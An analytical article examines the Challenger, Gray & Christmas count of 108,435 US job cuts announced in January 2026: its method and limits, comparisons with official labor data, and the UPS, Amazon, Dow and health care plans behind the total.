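# US job cuts announced in January 2026, the highest January total since 2009

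## What the January 2026 report counted and what it found

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, compiles and publishes a monthly count of the job cuts and hiring plans announced by US-based employers. Its *Challenger Report* for January 2026, released on 5 February, counted 108,435 announced cuts, up 118% from 49,795 in January 2025 and 205% from 35,553 in December. This was the highest January total since 2009, when employers announced 241,749 cuts. Employers also announced plans for 5,306 hires, the fewest for any January since the firm began tracking hiring plans in 2009.

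Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for a January Since 2009* (2026), published the same morning, cited "the depths of the Great Recession" in its headline comparison. The comparison is correct, but the January 2026 total was only 45% of the January 2009 total. The labor force has also grown, from about 146 million in 2003 to around 170 million in 2025, according to the economics site EconoFact. The January 2026 cuts equal roughly one job for every 1,570 people in the 2025 labor force.

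### The firm behind the count

Outplacement is the counseling, interview coaching and job-search help that employers buy for people they let go. James E. Challenger lost his own job in 1961 and, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *About us*, founded the country's first outplacement firm in 1966. A 2012 Fox Business profile, *Challenger Thrives in Challenging Economy*, gives the year as 1962. The firm also sells executive coaching.

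The firm tracked layoff announcements for years without publicity, because layoffs brought it customers. The tally became a regular part of news coverage in January 1993. Sears had just announced 50,000 layoffs, IBM was about to announce the first in its history, and reporters wanted a figure to go with their stories. "But there wasn't any data, so they called us," the founder's son John Challenger told Fox Business.

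So the firm has a commercial interest in public attention to layoffs, and a report that newspapers quote every month is good advertising. That is a reason to look closely at the method, but it is weak evidence that the firm inflates the figures, because the firm also publicizes low months. The headline of the edition before January's was about the lowest job cuts in 17 months.

### How the firm compiles the total

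The report counts positions that employers publicly say they will eliminate. The monthly reports do not describe how the firm finds these statements, and outsiders disagree about it. The statistics blog Statistical Ideas (2014), drawing on a phone call with one of the firm's leaders, describes a collection of company news tabulated by industry and place. CME Group, the futures exchange operator, says in its notes for traders on economic releases that the source is mass-layoff data from state labor departments. It also calls the report "basically a rehash" of the weekly figures on unemployment claims.

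That last description can't be right. In its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited a nurses' union press release and an article in the local news outlet Gothamist for 12 nursing positions that Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, eliminated after adopting new software. Twelve jobs is well under the size at which federal law would normally require a notice to the state, and the claims figures don't record why an employer cut a particular job. The firm may well use state filings, but it evidently uses other public sources too.

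Each month's total adds up the job cuts from a few hundred plans. Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracked nearly 450 plans in October 2025 and just under 400 in September, according to its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). Most plans are small, but a few cover tens of thousands of jobs, as the UPS and Amazon plans did in January, and one of those can include more cuts than hundreds of the others combined.

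Each cut is then assigned one stated reason, one industry and one place. The January tables of reasons and states each add up to 108,435. If an employer blames weak demand, high costs and new software for the same cuts, the firm compiling the report has to choose one reason. In the Montefiore case, the union said AI was replacing the nurses, while hospital leaders called that account misleading. The firm chose a category named "Technological Update (possibly AI)". These choices don't change the total, but they affect the breakdowns, including the 7% of January's cuts that the firm filed under AI.

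A company's industry label can also change. Marketplace's *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* (2025) listed 48,000 cuts at UPS among those in the October count. The firm recorded only 215 cuts in transportation that month and 47,878 in warehousing, so it must have counted UPS almost entirely under warehousing. Three months later it put UPS under transportation. The sharp fall in warehousing cuts and sharp rise in transportation cuts between those months therefore come largely from relabeling.

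The firm records the location of job cuts as the layoff site or the company's headquarters, whichever the announcement gives. It attributed 31,415 cuts to Georgia in January 2026, up from 267 a year earlier. UPS, which is based in Atlanta, had just announced 30,000 cuts across its network, so the Georgia figure is a very poor measure of the state's labor market.

The firm's reports don't say whether the total includes jobs abroad. "U.S.-based" describes the employer, not the job, and the firm states no rule excluding foreign positions. Its table has no row for them and assigns all 108,435 cuts to a US state or the District of Columbia. The firm may remove foreign jobs before it counts. More likely, some are included because multinationals often announce one worldwide number, which, without a breakdown, the firm would naturally enter under the state where the company has its headquarters.

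A later edition probably counted some jobs outside the United States. In *Challenger Report*, the firm's release for November 2026, Blumenfeld (2026) noted that Procter & Gamble planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Procter & Gamble is an Ohio company with plants around the world, and Ohio led all states that month with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The January total is therefore best read as jobs cut by US-based employers, an unknown and possibly sizable number of them outside the United States.

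### What the total mixes together and leaves out

Many of the people counted in announced job cuts are never dismissed. The firm notes under its January table that employers identify some reductions as workers who will take early retirement or "other special considerations" to leave. The total includes all of these positions. The firm lists "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" as a separate reason, but it attributed no cuts to that reason in January and only 1,295 in all of 2025, so most buyouts are presumably recorded under the business reason the employer gave for offering them.

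The total also doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, in which an employer shrinks its workforce by not replacing people who leave. In its note on the October 2025 release, CME Group adds that announced cuts can include eliminating open positions and withdrawing earlier hiring plans, where nobody loses a job. Announced cuts are also only plans, which employers may never carry out if circumstances change.

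The total also doesn't show when cuts will happen, because a plan to close a plant next month and a plan to shed staff over four years both enter it on the day of the announcement. According to the firm's July report, when employers announce cuts as a range or over several years, the firm "records the announced figure". The report doesn't specify which end of a range that means. The choice matters a good deal for a plan like Procter & Gamble's, where the top of the range is 50% higher than the bottom.

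The count also misses cuts that nobody announces, which are usually small. A company that lets three people go each month for a year will probably never appear in it. CME Group lists jobs eliminated in small batches as an omission, though twelve jobs at Montefiore were counted because a union drew attention to them. Large, well-known employers with communications departments are bound to be over-represented, and the firm that compiles the count doesn't correct for this. Statistical Ideas complained in 2014 that the series has no adjustment for sampling bias and no estimate of error, and the 2026 reports don't address either problem.

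This weakens comparisons over long periods in particular. The dot-com bust was not far worse for workers than the Great Recession, yet the firm counted 1,956,876 announced cuts in 2001 and only 1,288,030 in 2009. The earliest figures look even less reliable. The count rose from 9,850 in the first quarter of 1989 to 107,052 in the first quarter of 1990, which more likely reflects better collection than an elevenfold rise in layoffs. The 1992 total looks like an estimate, since it is exactly 500,000 and marked with an asterisk, and the year's last two quarters differ by a single job. The figures from 2009 to 2026 are less suspect, but "highest since 2009" still describes only the announcements that one firm found.

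According to an older handbook entry, O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, the firm doesn't revise past figures, and the January total was still 108,435 in the July 2026 report. The firm does correct mistakes in its text. Secondary sources also contain mistakes. The CME Group note on the January release misprints the total for the month as 108,135 and the total for the year before as 47,795.

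The series is not seasonally adjusted. Most official labor data are adjusted to remove an estimate of the regular yearly pattern, so that January can be compared with December. Econbrowser's *The Layoff Announcement-Labor Force Ratio and Recessions, 1989-2025* (2026) compares the series with past recessions, but only after seasonally adjusting it with the Census Bureau's software and dividing it by the labor force.

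The seasonal pattern he was removing is substantial. From 1989 to 2025, employers announced an average of 207,756 cuts in the first quarter, more than in any other quarter, even though pandemic layoffs in spring 2020 raised the second-quarter average. Fourth-quarter announcements have fallen, from an average of 74,733 cuts a month in 2003 to 2013 to 42,927 in the decade after. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributed the drop to social media making layoffs before the holidays look especially cruel.

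### The official measures

Four government-related series cover some of the same ground.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Each month it asks a sample of employers how many job openings they had, how many people they hired or laid off, and how many quit. The survey counts layoffs after they happen, whether or not the employer announced them.

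Initial claims are the number of new applications for unemployment benefits each week. Workers file these themselves, usually within days of losing a job, according to *WARN Act Layoffs vs Initial Unemployment Claims* by the private tracker LayoffAlert. An announced cut leads to no claim if the position was vacant or if its holder retires or goes straight to another job.

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and of mass layoffs affecting 50 or more workers, according to LayoffAlert's *WARN Act Database*. WARN notices go to the workers and to state governments, so they are closer to an announcement than the other official series are. But they are legally required and cover particular workplaces, whereas a chief executive can announce a round company-wide number and work out the details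 later.

Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland collected these notices state by state to see whether they were a useful indicator. In *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss* (2024), they found that the number of workers affected rises and falls with JOLTS layoffs and moves ahead of initial claims. LayoffAlert describes the reverse order in recessions, with claims reacting first. The Cleveland result deserves more weight because it rests on a formal statistical test across states and is what one would expect from notices that have to arrive two months early.

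In its monthly payroll survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also asks employers how many people are on their payrolls. The change from the month before is the "jobs added" figure. Because this figure is net, more hiring by other employers can hide heavy layoffs, and weak hiring can make it negative even when layoffs are few.

These measures diverged widely in November 2026. Announced cuts rose 71% from the previous month to 75,321. Payrolls fell by 6,000, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet Horsley and Martin's *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (2026) reported that new claims for benefits had just dropped to their lowest level in decades. All three can be true if employers are planning cuts and hiring very little but laying off few people for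 now.

### From 2025 into January

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for December put the number of job cuts announced in 2025 at 1,206,374, up 58% from 2024 and the seventh-highest annual total since 1989.

| Month | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 82,307 | 49,795 |
| February | 84,638 | 172,017 |
| March | 90,309 | 275,240 |
| April | 64,789 | 105,441 |
| May | 63,816 | 93,816 |
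| June | 48,786 | 47,999 |
| July | 25,885 | 62,075 |
| August | 75,891 | 85,979 |
| September | 72,821 | 54,064 |
| October | 55,597 | 153,074 |
| November | 57,727 | 71,321 |
| December | 38,792 | 35,553 |

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, accounted for 293,753 of the cuts announced in 2025, nearly a quarter of the total. These cuts affected federal workers and contractors, and they made March the highest month of the year. Without them, the 2025 total would be 912,621, still about 20% more than all the cuts announced in 2024.

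October's 153,074 cuts were the most for any October since 2003, and this time the private sector was responsible, above all UPS and Amazon. Employers also announced more separate plans than in March, nearly 450 against roughly 350, so those two companies did not account for the whole increase. The figure drew unusual attention because a government shutdown had stopped the official jobs report. Marketplace noted that people had to rely on private data, and that state unemployment claims had not risen.

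Announced cuts then fell to 35,553 in December, the lowest monthly total since July 2024. Andy Challenger called this, together with higher hiring plans, "a positive sign". Four weeks later he said employers had decided on most of January's cuts at the end of 2025. If he was right, December's total was low partly because companies waited until after the holidays to announce cuts, and the 205% increase from December to January is largely due to this timing.

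The 118% increase over January 2025 avoids the seasonal problem but starts from an unusually low base. Compared with January 2024, the increase is 32%. Combining December and January partly addresses the timing problem. Employers announced 143,988 cuts across the two months, 63% more than in the same months a year earlier and 23% more than two years earlier. These increases are real but much smaller than either headline percentage. UPS and Amazon accounted for 46,000 of the cuts.

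## The companies and sectors behind the cuts

Transportation, technology, health care and chemicals accounted for 75,342 of the 108,435 job cuts announced in January 2026, or 69%. Employers in these four industries had announced 13,500 cuts a year earlier. Employers in all other industries combined announced slightly fewer cuts than in January 2025, so the increase came entirely from these four.

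| Industry | January 2025 | January 2026 | Largest plan the firm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 1,412 | 31,243 | UPS, 30,000 |
| Technology | 7,488 | 22,291 | Amazon, 16,000 |
| Health care and health products | 2,876 | 17,107 | None |
| Chemicals | 1,724 | 4,701 | Dow, about 4,500 |
| All other industries | 36,295 | 33,093 | |

In three of the four sectors, a single company accounted for most of the cuts. Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* (2026) linked almost half of the month's cuts to these three companies, UPS, Amazon and Dow. UPS announced its plan on Tuesday 27 January, Amazon on Wednesday and Dow on Thursday, but the plans have little in common apart from their timing.

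### UPS and its Amazon parcels

On its January earnings call, UPS told investors that it expected to reduce operational positions "by up to 30,000" during 2026. Most of these jobs are in its warehouses and on its delivery routes. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted the full 30,000, which made up 96% of the transportation total. Other transportation employers announced 1,243 cuts, fewer than the whole industry had announced a year earlier.

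The firm wrote that UPS was cutting the jobs "after severing ties with Amazon", and it evidently counted them as a contract loss. Neither description fits very well, because UPS chose to give up part of the Amazon work, and Amazon was still its largest customer in October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026).

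UPS gave up the work because much of it lost money. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the company said in January 2025 that its Amazon deliveries were "extraordinarily dilutive" to margins, meaning that they lowered its average profit margin. About 60% of the Amazon business lost money, according to FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing*. The losses came from parcels shipped from Amazon's own warehouses. Returns and parcels from independent retailers who sell through Amazon's site were more profitable.

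Brian Dykes, UPS's chief financial officer, told Fortune (2025) that UPS's and Amazon's strategies had diverged. Amazon had built warehouses suited to short trips to the customer's door, while UPS runs a network designed for long distances and complicated shipments. The two companies agreed to cut the volume UPS carries for Amazon by more than half by June 2026, which meant about a million fewer parcels a day in 2025 and another million in 2026.

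UPS cuts jobs some time after its parcel volume falls. Fewer parcels first mean fewer hours of work, and UPS planned to cut about 25 million hours in 2026. Once enough hours are gone, the company can eliminate some positions, and eventually it can close a building and send the remaining parcels through another. UPS closed 93 US buildings in 2025 and had selected 24 more to close in the first half of 2026.

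UPS's cuts had other causes besides Amazon. The company carried 2.4 million fewer US parcels a day in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and Dykes attributed only "more than half" of that drop to Amazon and to other low-paying online orders that UPS had deliberately shed. Handling a parcel costs UPS 28% less in an automated building than in a conventional one, and it planned to automate another 24 buildings during the year. It was also handing some doorstep deliveries in its economy service to the US Postal Service, so it needed fewer drivers.

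Most of the Amazon parcels that UPS gave up are presumably still being delivered. Amazon has its own growing delivery business, so part of the work probably moved to other employers. A count of announced cuts includes the jobs UPS removes but not any added elsewhere as a result.

#### How UPS carried out the plan

UPS was the largest entry in the January count, but Dykes said that month that the company would make the reductions through attrition and a second voluntary buyout for full-time drivers, rather than mainly through layoffs. UPS made its 2025 cuts in much the same way, and most of those cuts were to part-time roles, according to Fortune. The Challenger report counts part-time and full-time jobs equally.

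The Teamsters, the drivers' union, opposed the buyout. FreightWaves covered the dispute in *UPS to cap driver buyouts at 7,500 after Teamster pushback*. In late February, UPS offered buyouts of $150,000 each to about 105,000 drivers. The union argued that the company was violating its contract by dealing directly with workers over their jobs. It failed to stop the buyouts in federal court but continued to challenge them through the contract's grievance procedure, and in March UPS withdrew the offer in 13 central states.

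The two sides then settled. UPS could make the offer nationwide but would accept no more than 7,500 drivers, giving preference to those with more seniority. It also promised not to offer any further severance programs before the contract expires on 31 July 2028.

More drivers applied than the cap allowed. Carol Tomé, the chief executive, told analysts that UPS had accepted the full 7,500 and that 77% of them were leaving in April, according to MarketBeat. About 3,000 had taken a much less generous offer the previous fall. To reach 30,000, UPS would have to cut about 22,500 positions in other ways. The company's running totals don't separate people who left voluntarily from any it dismissed when it closed a building.

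In April, Dykes said UPS had nearly 25,000 fewer operational jobs than a year earlier (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). On its July earnings call, UPS (2026) said the reduction was nearly 30,000 compared with the first half of 2025, and that it had closed 45 buildings since January.

The difference also includes many positions that UPS removed in the second half of 2025, before the January announcement, so it doesn't show that UPS finished the whole plan in six months. The April figure covers a quarter that ended before most of the 7,500 drivers had left.

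In July, Dykes put the combined reduction for 2025 and 2026 at nearly 78,000 positions. UPS had reported 48,000 for 2025, including 15,000 fewer seasonal jobs than the year before. That leaves about 30,000 for 2026, so the company still expected to carry out the plan in full. In 2025 it cut 34,000 warehouse and driver jobs, more than its first estimate of 20,000.

UPS was shrinking even though it was not in distress. It raised its profit forecast in both July and October, and the adjusted operating margin of its US parcel business rose from 6.4% to 7% in the third quarter. Estrada (2026) reported in *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter* that UPS's core volume had returned to growth and that the company wanted to hire 100,000 seasonal workers for the holidays.

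### Amazon's corporate jobs

Amazon's 16,000 cuts make up 72% of the technology total. The rest of the industry announced 6,291.

Beth Galetti, who runs human resources at Amazon, explained the cuts in a memo to employees, writing that the company was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy" (Amazon, 2026). She presented them as a continuation of reorganizations that many teams had completed in October and others had not. According to the German broadcaster DW, the two rounds totaled around 30,000 corporate jobs at a company with more than 1.5 million employees, most of them in warehouses.

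The memo doesn't mention AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) noted that Amazon had said it planned to replace corporate workers with generative AI, and that it had also been reducing a workforce that swelled during the pandemic. Andy Challenger thought over-hiring and excess layers explained this round better than AI, despite chief executive Andy Jassy's forecasts about AI and jobs. Amazon didn't identify the business units affected, so either explanation is hard to check from outside.

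Amazon's cuts were more like conventional layoffs than UPS's were. Amazon gave most of its affected US employees 90 days, until about the end of April, to look for another job inside the company. Those who didn't find one, or didn't want one, would get severance pay, outplacement services and other help. Some people presumably found new roles, so fewer than 16,000 may have left. Galetti said Amazon would also keep hiring in areas it considered strategic.

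Not all of Amazon's cuts were in the United States. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described them as corporate jobs worldwide, and Galetti wrote that the timing abroad would vary with local requirements. She gave no breakdown by country. Challenger, Gray & Christmas still attributed all 16,000 cuts to Amazon in its comments on the technology sector, and recorded 19,526 cuts in Washington, Amazon's home state. The firm appears to have counted the full worldwide number, which is fairly strong evidence that the January total includes some foreign jobs.

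### Health care

Health care is the only one of the four sectors for which the firm named no employer. Employers in the sector, which covers hospitals, other care providers and makers of health products, announced 17,107 cuts in January. That was the most since April 2020, when they announced 19,453 after the pandemic had stopped much routine treatment. The January total was six times the figure a year earlier and nearly ten times December's 1,768.

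Andy Challenger blamed inflation, high labor costs and lower payments from Medicare and Medicaid. Medicare is the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid is the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes. Governments largely control the rates these programs pay, so hospitals can't simply charge them more when costs rise. If nurses' wages go up and the rates don't, the hospital has to absorb the difference, which grows if the rates fall. Staff are a large part of a hospital's costs, so managers looking for savings soon consider cutting jobs. Challenger said some had also reduced pay and benefits.

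This plausibly explains why hospitals might cut jobs over a year or two, but it is less convincing for a tenfold rise in one month, because hospitals' costs and the rates they receive didn't change nearly that much between December and January. A jump that large more likely comes from one or two very large announcements, as it did in the other three sectors. The employers might not be hospitals, since the category includes manufacturers.

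### Dow

Chemical companies announced 4,701 cuts, about 4,500 of them at Dow. This was the sector's highest monthly total since February 2016, when it announced 6,640, mainly because of the merger between Dow Chemical and DuPont.

On 29 January Dow (2026) announced "Transform to Outperform", a program to add at least $2 billion to operating earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, "in part by utilizing AI and automation". Dow expected about two-thirds of the gain to come from productivity and the rest from growth.

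Dow budgeted $600 million to $800 million for severance, or roughly $133,000 to $178,000 for each of the 4,500 roles, so unlike UPS it was not relying mainly on attrition. It expected one-time cash costs of $800 million to $1 billion in 2026, $300 million to $500 million in 2027 and none in 2028. If severance follows the same schedule, most of the departures would come in 2026 and the rest in 2027.

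Dow had strong reasons to save money regardless of what AI could do. It lost $2.4 billion in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive, and its sales fell about 7% to around $40 billion. Its fourth-quarter loss was about $1.5 billion, compared with $35 million a year before. An earlier savings program had led to about 1,500 layoffs, and Dow was planning to close three plants in Europe. In the January release, chief executive Jim Fitterling referred to a "prolonged trough" in the industry.

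News outlets emphasized different causes in their headlines that day. Michigan Public ran *Dow to cut about 4,500 jobs as emphasis shifts to AI* (2026), while Virginia Business published a Reuters story as *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026). The two can both be right, since weak demand and heavy losses explain why Dow wanted a smaller payroll, and AI and automation are part of how it expected to manage with fewer workers.

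The 4,500 roles equal 13% of Dow's workforce of about 34,600. Dow has manufacturing sites in 29 countries and did not say what share of the cuts would be in the US. It said it would consult "local stakeholders in each region", so some of the cuts must have been planned for other countries. Executives also said they would reduce third-party roles, meaning work that outside companies do for Dow. Those cuts are in addition to the 4,500, and the January count probably leaves them out.

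### Pinterest and other plans that cited AI

Employers cited AI for 7,624 of January's cuts. If the firm attributed all of Dow's cuts to AI, as its comments on the chemical sector suggest, Dow accounts for nearly 60% of that total.

CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026) named Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, as the other company that attributed its layoffs partly to AI. Pinterest told regulators it would cut "less than 15%" of its workforce and give up some office space. It had 5,205 employees at the end of September 2025, so the cuts would affect fewer than about 780 people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut 'Less Than 15%' of Staff Amid AI Push*. The company expected to finish by the end of September 2026 and to spend $35 million to $45 million.

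Pinterest, unlike Dow, explained its cuts as a way to move resources toward "AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and execution" and to prioritize products that use AI. A company can cut jobs for this reason even if it has no software to do the departing employees' work, because it needs the money for other people and projects.

Pinterest published only an upper limit on the size of its layoffs, and some employees wanted to know more. Two of them created a tool to track the layoffs, and Pinterest fired them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool*.

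Dow and Pinterest account for at most about 5,280 of the cuts the firm attributed to AI. The firm did not name the employers behind the remaining cuts, which number at least roughly 2,300.

### The remaining industries

Outside the four largest sectors, many industries announced fewer cuts than in January 2025. Retailers announced 3,193, half as many as a year earlier. Financial companies announced 3,635, down from 4,529, and the automotive industry announced 2,635, down from 4,549.

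The exceptions included aerospace and defense, where cuts rose from 82 to 2,751, and apparel, where they rose from 633 to 2,055. Transport Topics reported that Nike and the exercise-bike maker Peloton also announced cuts in January. Nike's cuts probably explain some of the apparel figure.

Media companies announced 510 cuts, and 21 industries in the firm's table had more. CBS News mistakenly listed media fifth among the sectors that cut most, probably because the firm discusses media right after chemicals in its text.

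### The state figures

Georgia, Michigan and Washington account for 65% of the national total. Georgia's figure is high because of UPS, and Washington's presumably because of Amazon, which has its headquarters in Seattle. Without the UPS and Amazon plans, the totals would be 1,415 cuts in Georgia and 3,526 in Washington.

Assigning each plan to one state also understates the cuts in other states. Announced cuts in California fell from 11,862 to 8,286, for example, but that decline may not be real, because UPS drivers and Amazon office staff in California could have lost their jobs without being counted in the state's total.

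Michigan's total is much harder to explain. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 19,714 cuts there, up from 2,923 in January 2025 and equal to two-thirds of the state's total for all of 2025. Dow is based in Midland, Michigan, but its 4,500 cuts leave more than 15,000 unaccounted for. Neither the firm nor Michigan Public's *Michigan lost more jobs in January than every state but one* (2026), which repeated the firm's figure, named another employer in the state.

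The car industry can't explain most of Michigan's cuts, because the industry table lists only 2,635 automotive cuts nationwide. Even if all of those and all the chemical industry's cuts were in Michigan, 12,378 of the state's cuts would remain unexplained. Excluding UPS and Amazon, health care is the only industry with enough cuts to account for the rest by itself.

A single very large layoff plan in health care may explain both the Michigan figure and the sector's highest total since 2020. If Michigan's unexplained cuts were all in health care, the rest of the country would have had about 1,900 health care cuts, close to December's national figure for the sector. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't identify an employer, and several smaller plans in different industries could have produced the same state total.

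If a hospital system had laid off 15,000 people within Michigan, a statewide broadcaster would very likely have mentioned it in a story about job losses. It seems more plausible that the employer has its headquarters in Michigan and staff in many states, or that the firm's table contains a mistake. Until somebody identifies the employer, the Michigan figure is weak evidence about the state's labor market, and the health care figure is weak evidence that hospitals in general had begun to cut more jobs.

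## The reasons employers gave

Contract loss was the most common stated reason in January, with 30,784 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January* (2026). Market and economic conditions came second with 28,392, followed by restructuring with 20,044. AI came fifth, with 7% of the total, and tariffs accounted for less than 1%.

| Stated reason | January 2026 | Share | All of 2025 | Share |
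|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract loss | 30,784 | 28.4% | 16,797 | 1.4% |
| Market/economic conditions | 28,392 | 26.2% | 253,206 | 21.0% |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | 18.5% | 133,611 | 11.1% |
| Closing | 12,738 | 11.7% | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 7,624 | 7.0% | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| Cost-cutting | 3,832 | 3.5% | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Demand downturn | 2,172 | 2.0% | 9,802 | 0.8% |
| Expiration of the electric vehicle tax credit | 1,100 | 1.0% | 7,648 | 0.6% |
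| DOGE downstream impact | 826 | 0.8% | 20,976 | 1.7% |
| Acquisition/merger | 499 | 0.5% | 25,622 | 2.1% |
| Tariffs | 294 | 0.3% | 7,908 | 0.7% |
| DOGE actions | 0 | 0% | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Bankruptcy | 0 | 0% | 38,883 | 3.2% |
| No reason provided | 0 | 0% | 21,918 | 1.8% |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 0 | 0% | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| All other reasons | 130 | 0.1% | 28,323 | 2.3% |

The firm found a reason for every cut announced in January, but found none for 21,918 of those announced in 2025. Its researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to the business news site CFO Dive.

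### What the categories cover

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' monthly reports don't define the reasons, but the firm's commentary describes some of them. *Summer Lull Ends* (2025), the release for July 2025, describes cuts under market and economic conditions as a response to "economic uncertainty, inflation, and shifting demand". Closings refers to the closing of stores, plants, departments or other units. "DOGE downstream impact" covers cuts at private and nonprofit organizations that lost federal funding, while direct federal cuts are counted under "DOGE actions". Contract loss covers cuts made after an employer loses a major customer.

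Many of these categories overlap because they describe different parts of the same decision. Weak demand is a cause, saving money is a goal, and restructuring or closing a unit is a way to reach that goal. If a retailer's sales fall and it merges two divisions and shuts 50 stores to save money, the cuts could reasonably go under market and economic conditions, demand downturn, cost-cutting, restructuring or closing. The firm that compiles the figures presumably uses the reason the employer emphasized.

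Small differences between the numbers of cuts attributed to restructuring, cost-cutting and economic conditions mean very little. Their combined share, 48% of January's cuts, is more informative.

### Which companies fill which categories

The firm doesn't publish the reason it recorded for each company. For the largest plans, though, most reasons can be ruled out because their category totals are too small.

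Contract loss, the leading reason for January's job cuts, is the only category large enough to include UPS's 30,000 cuts. Unless those cuts were split between categories, UPS's decision to carry fewer Amazon parcels accounts for 97% of the contract-loss cuts, and all other employers together account for 784. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), the contract-loss total for the year had risen to only 31,817, so February and March added about 1,000.

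Challenger, Gray & Christmas almost certainly listed UPS's cuts under a different reason three months earlier. The firm attributed only 1,185 job cuts to contract loss in October 2025, the month UPS announced 48,000. Cost-cutting, with 50,437, was the only category large enough to include all 48,000. UPS was already giving up Amazon parcels in October, so the change of category doesn't reflect a new cause.

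Amazon's 16,000 January cuts would fit under either market and economic conditions or restructuring. Restructuring is much more likely, since the firm wrote that Amazon was cutting jobs "as it restructures its layers of management". If so, Amazon accounts for 80% of January's restructuring cuts, and the remaining 4,044 are well below the 2025 average of about 11,100 a month.

The firm probably counted Amazon's previous round of cuts under a reason other than restructuring too. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October, according to Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years*, but the firm recorded only 7,588 restructuring cuts that month. AI is the most likely category. The firm attributed 31,039 cuts to AI in October, and technology companies other than Amazon announced only about 19,300 cuts for any reason. If the AI total didn't include Amazon's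 cuts, a large part of it would have to come from other industries.

If that guess is right, the firm filed half of Amazon's reorganization under AI and the other half under restructuring. Filing the January half under AI too would have raised AI's share of the month's cuts from 7% to 22%.

Dow's roughly 4,500 cuts probably make up most of the January total attributed to AI, because few other categories could include them. The cost-cutting total is too small, and so is the restructuring total if it also includes Amazon's cuts. Market and economic conditions would have been a defensible category for Dow's cuts, though, given the company's losses.

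The health care cuts are harder to assign to a category. Andy Challenger blamed them on inflation, labor costs and lower government payments, which suggests that many of the 17,107 were counted under market and economic conditions. If the unexplained Michigan total comes from a single plan of about 15,000 jobs, that plan would fit only under economic conditions once UPS and Amazon are assigned. One unidentified employer would then account for more than half of the cuts in that category. This is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to treat the category as a measure of how businesses in general were doing.

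CME Group concluded that "business activity is shrinking" from the three largest reasons, which cover 73% of the cuts. Contract loss and restructuring are doubtful evidence for that, because UPS was giving up work that mostly lost money and Amazon described its cuts as a way to remove bureaucracy. If both companies are in the categories where they seem to be, they account for 58% of the cuts behind CME Group's conclusion. The 28,392 cuts under market and economic conditions are better evidence. That is more than the 2025 monthly average of about 21,100, but less than the 35,909 that employers announced for the same reason in May 2025.

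### The change from 2025

DOGE was the leading reason employers gave for job cuts in 2025, but in January 2026 it accounted for only 826 cuts, all of them downstream. Counting DOGE cuts lowers every other reason's share of the 2025 total, so leaving them out makes the comparison with January fairer.

On that basis, market and economic conditions accounted for 28% of the 2025 cuts, slightly more than in January 2026. From 2025 to January, the share attributed to closings fell from 21% to 12%, and the share attributed to AI rose from 6% to 7%. The combined share for economic conditions, restructuring and cost-cutting fell slightly, from 51% to 48%.

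Only contract loss increased sharply, from 2% to 28%, and UPS accounted for nearly all of the increase. The absence of bankruptcies in January may also mean little, because a few failed retail chains can produce thousands of cuts in one month and none in the next.

### How the AI category developed

Challenger, Gray & Christmas first recorded AI as a reason for job cuts in May 2023, when it counted 3,900 cuts attributed to AI. Shin (2023) reports in *The A.I. job culling has already begun* that all of them were in the technology industry and that the firm didn't name the companies. Andy Challenger said he was surprised by how quickly employers had begun to cite AI.

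For a while, few other employers cited AI as a reason for job cuts. *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May* (Constantz, 2024) put the total at only about 4,600 by February 2024. The total reached 16,989 by the end of 2024, about 1% of all cuts announced in 2023 and 2024, and then more than quadrupled in 2025. Including January 2026, it was 79,449, or 3% of all cuts announced since the start of 2023.

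| Period | AI-attributed cuts |
|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 |
| January to May 2025 | 0 |
| June 2025 | 75 |
| July 2025 | 10,300 |
| August and September 2025 | 7,000 |
| October 2025 | 31,039 |
| November 2025 | 6,280 |
| December 2025 | 142 |
| January 2026 | 7,624 |

The monthly figures for AI-attributed cuts, some of them calculated here from the firm's running totals, vary widely. October made up 57% of the 2025 total. Dow's announcement probably accounts for most of the rise from 142 cuts in December to 7,624 in January. AI-attributed cuts became more common after mid-2025, but a month or two is too short a period to measure a trend.

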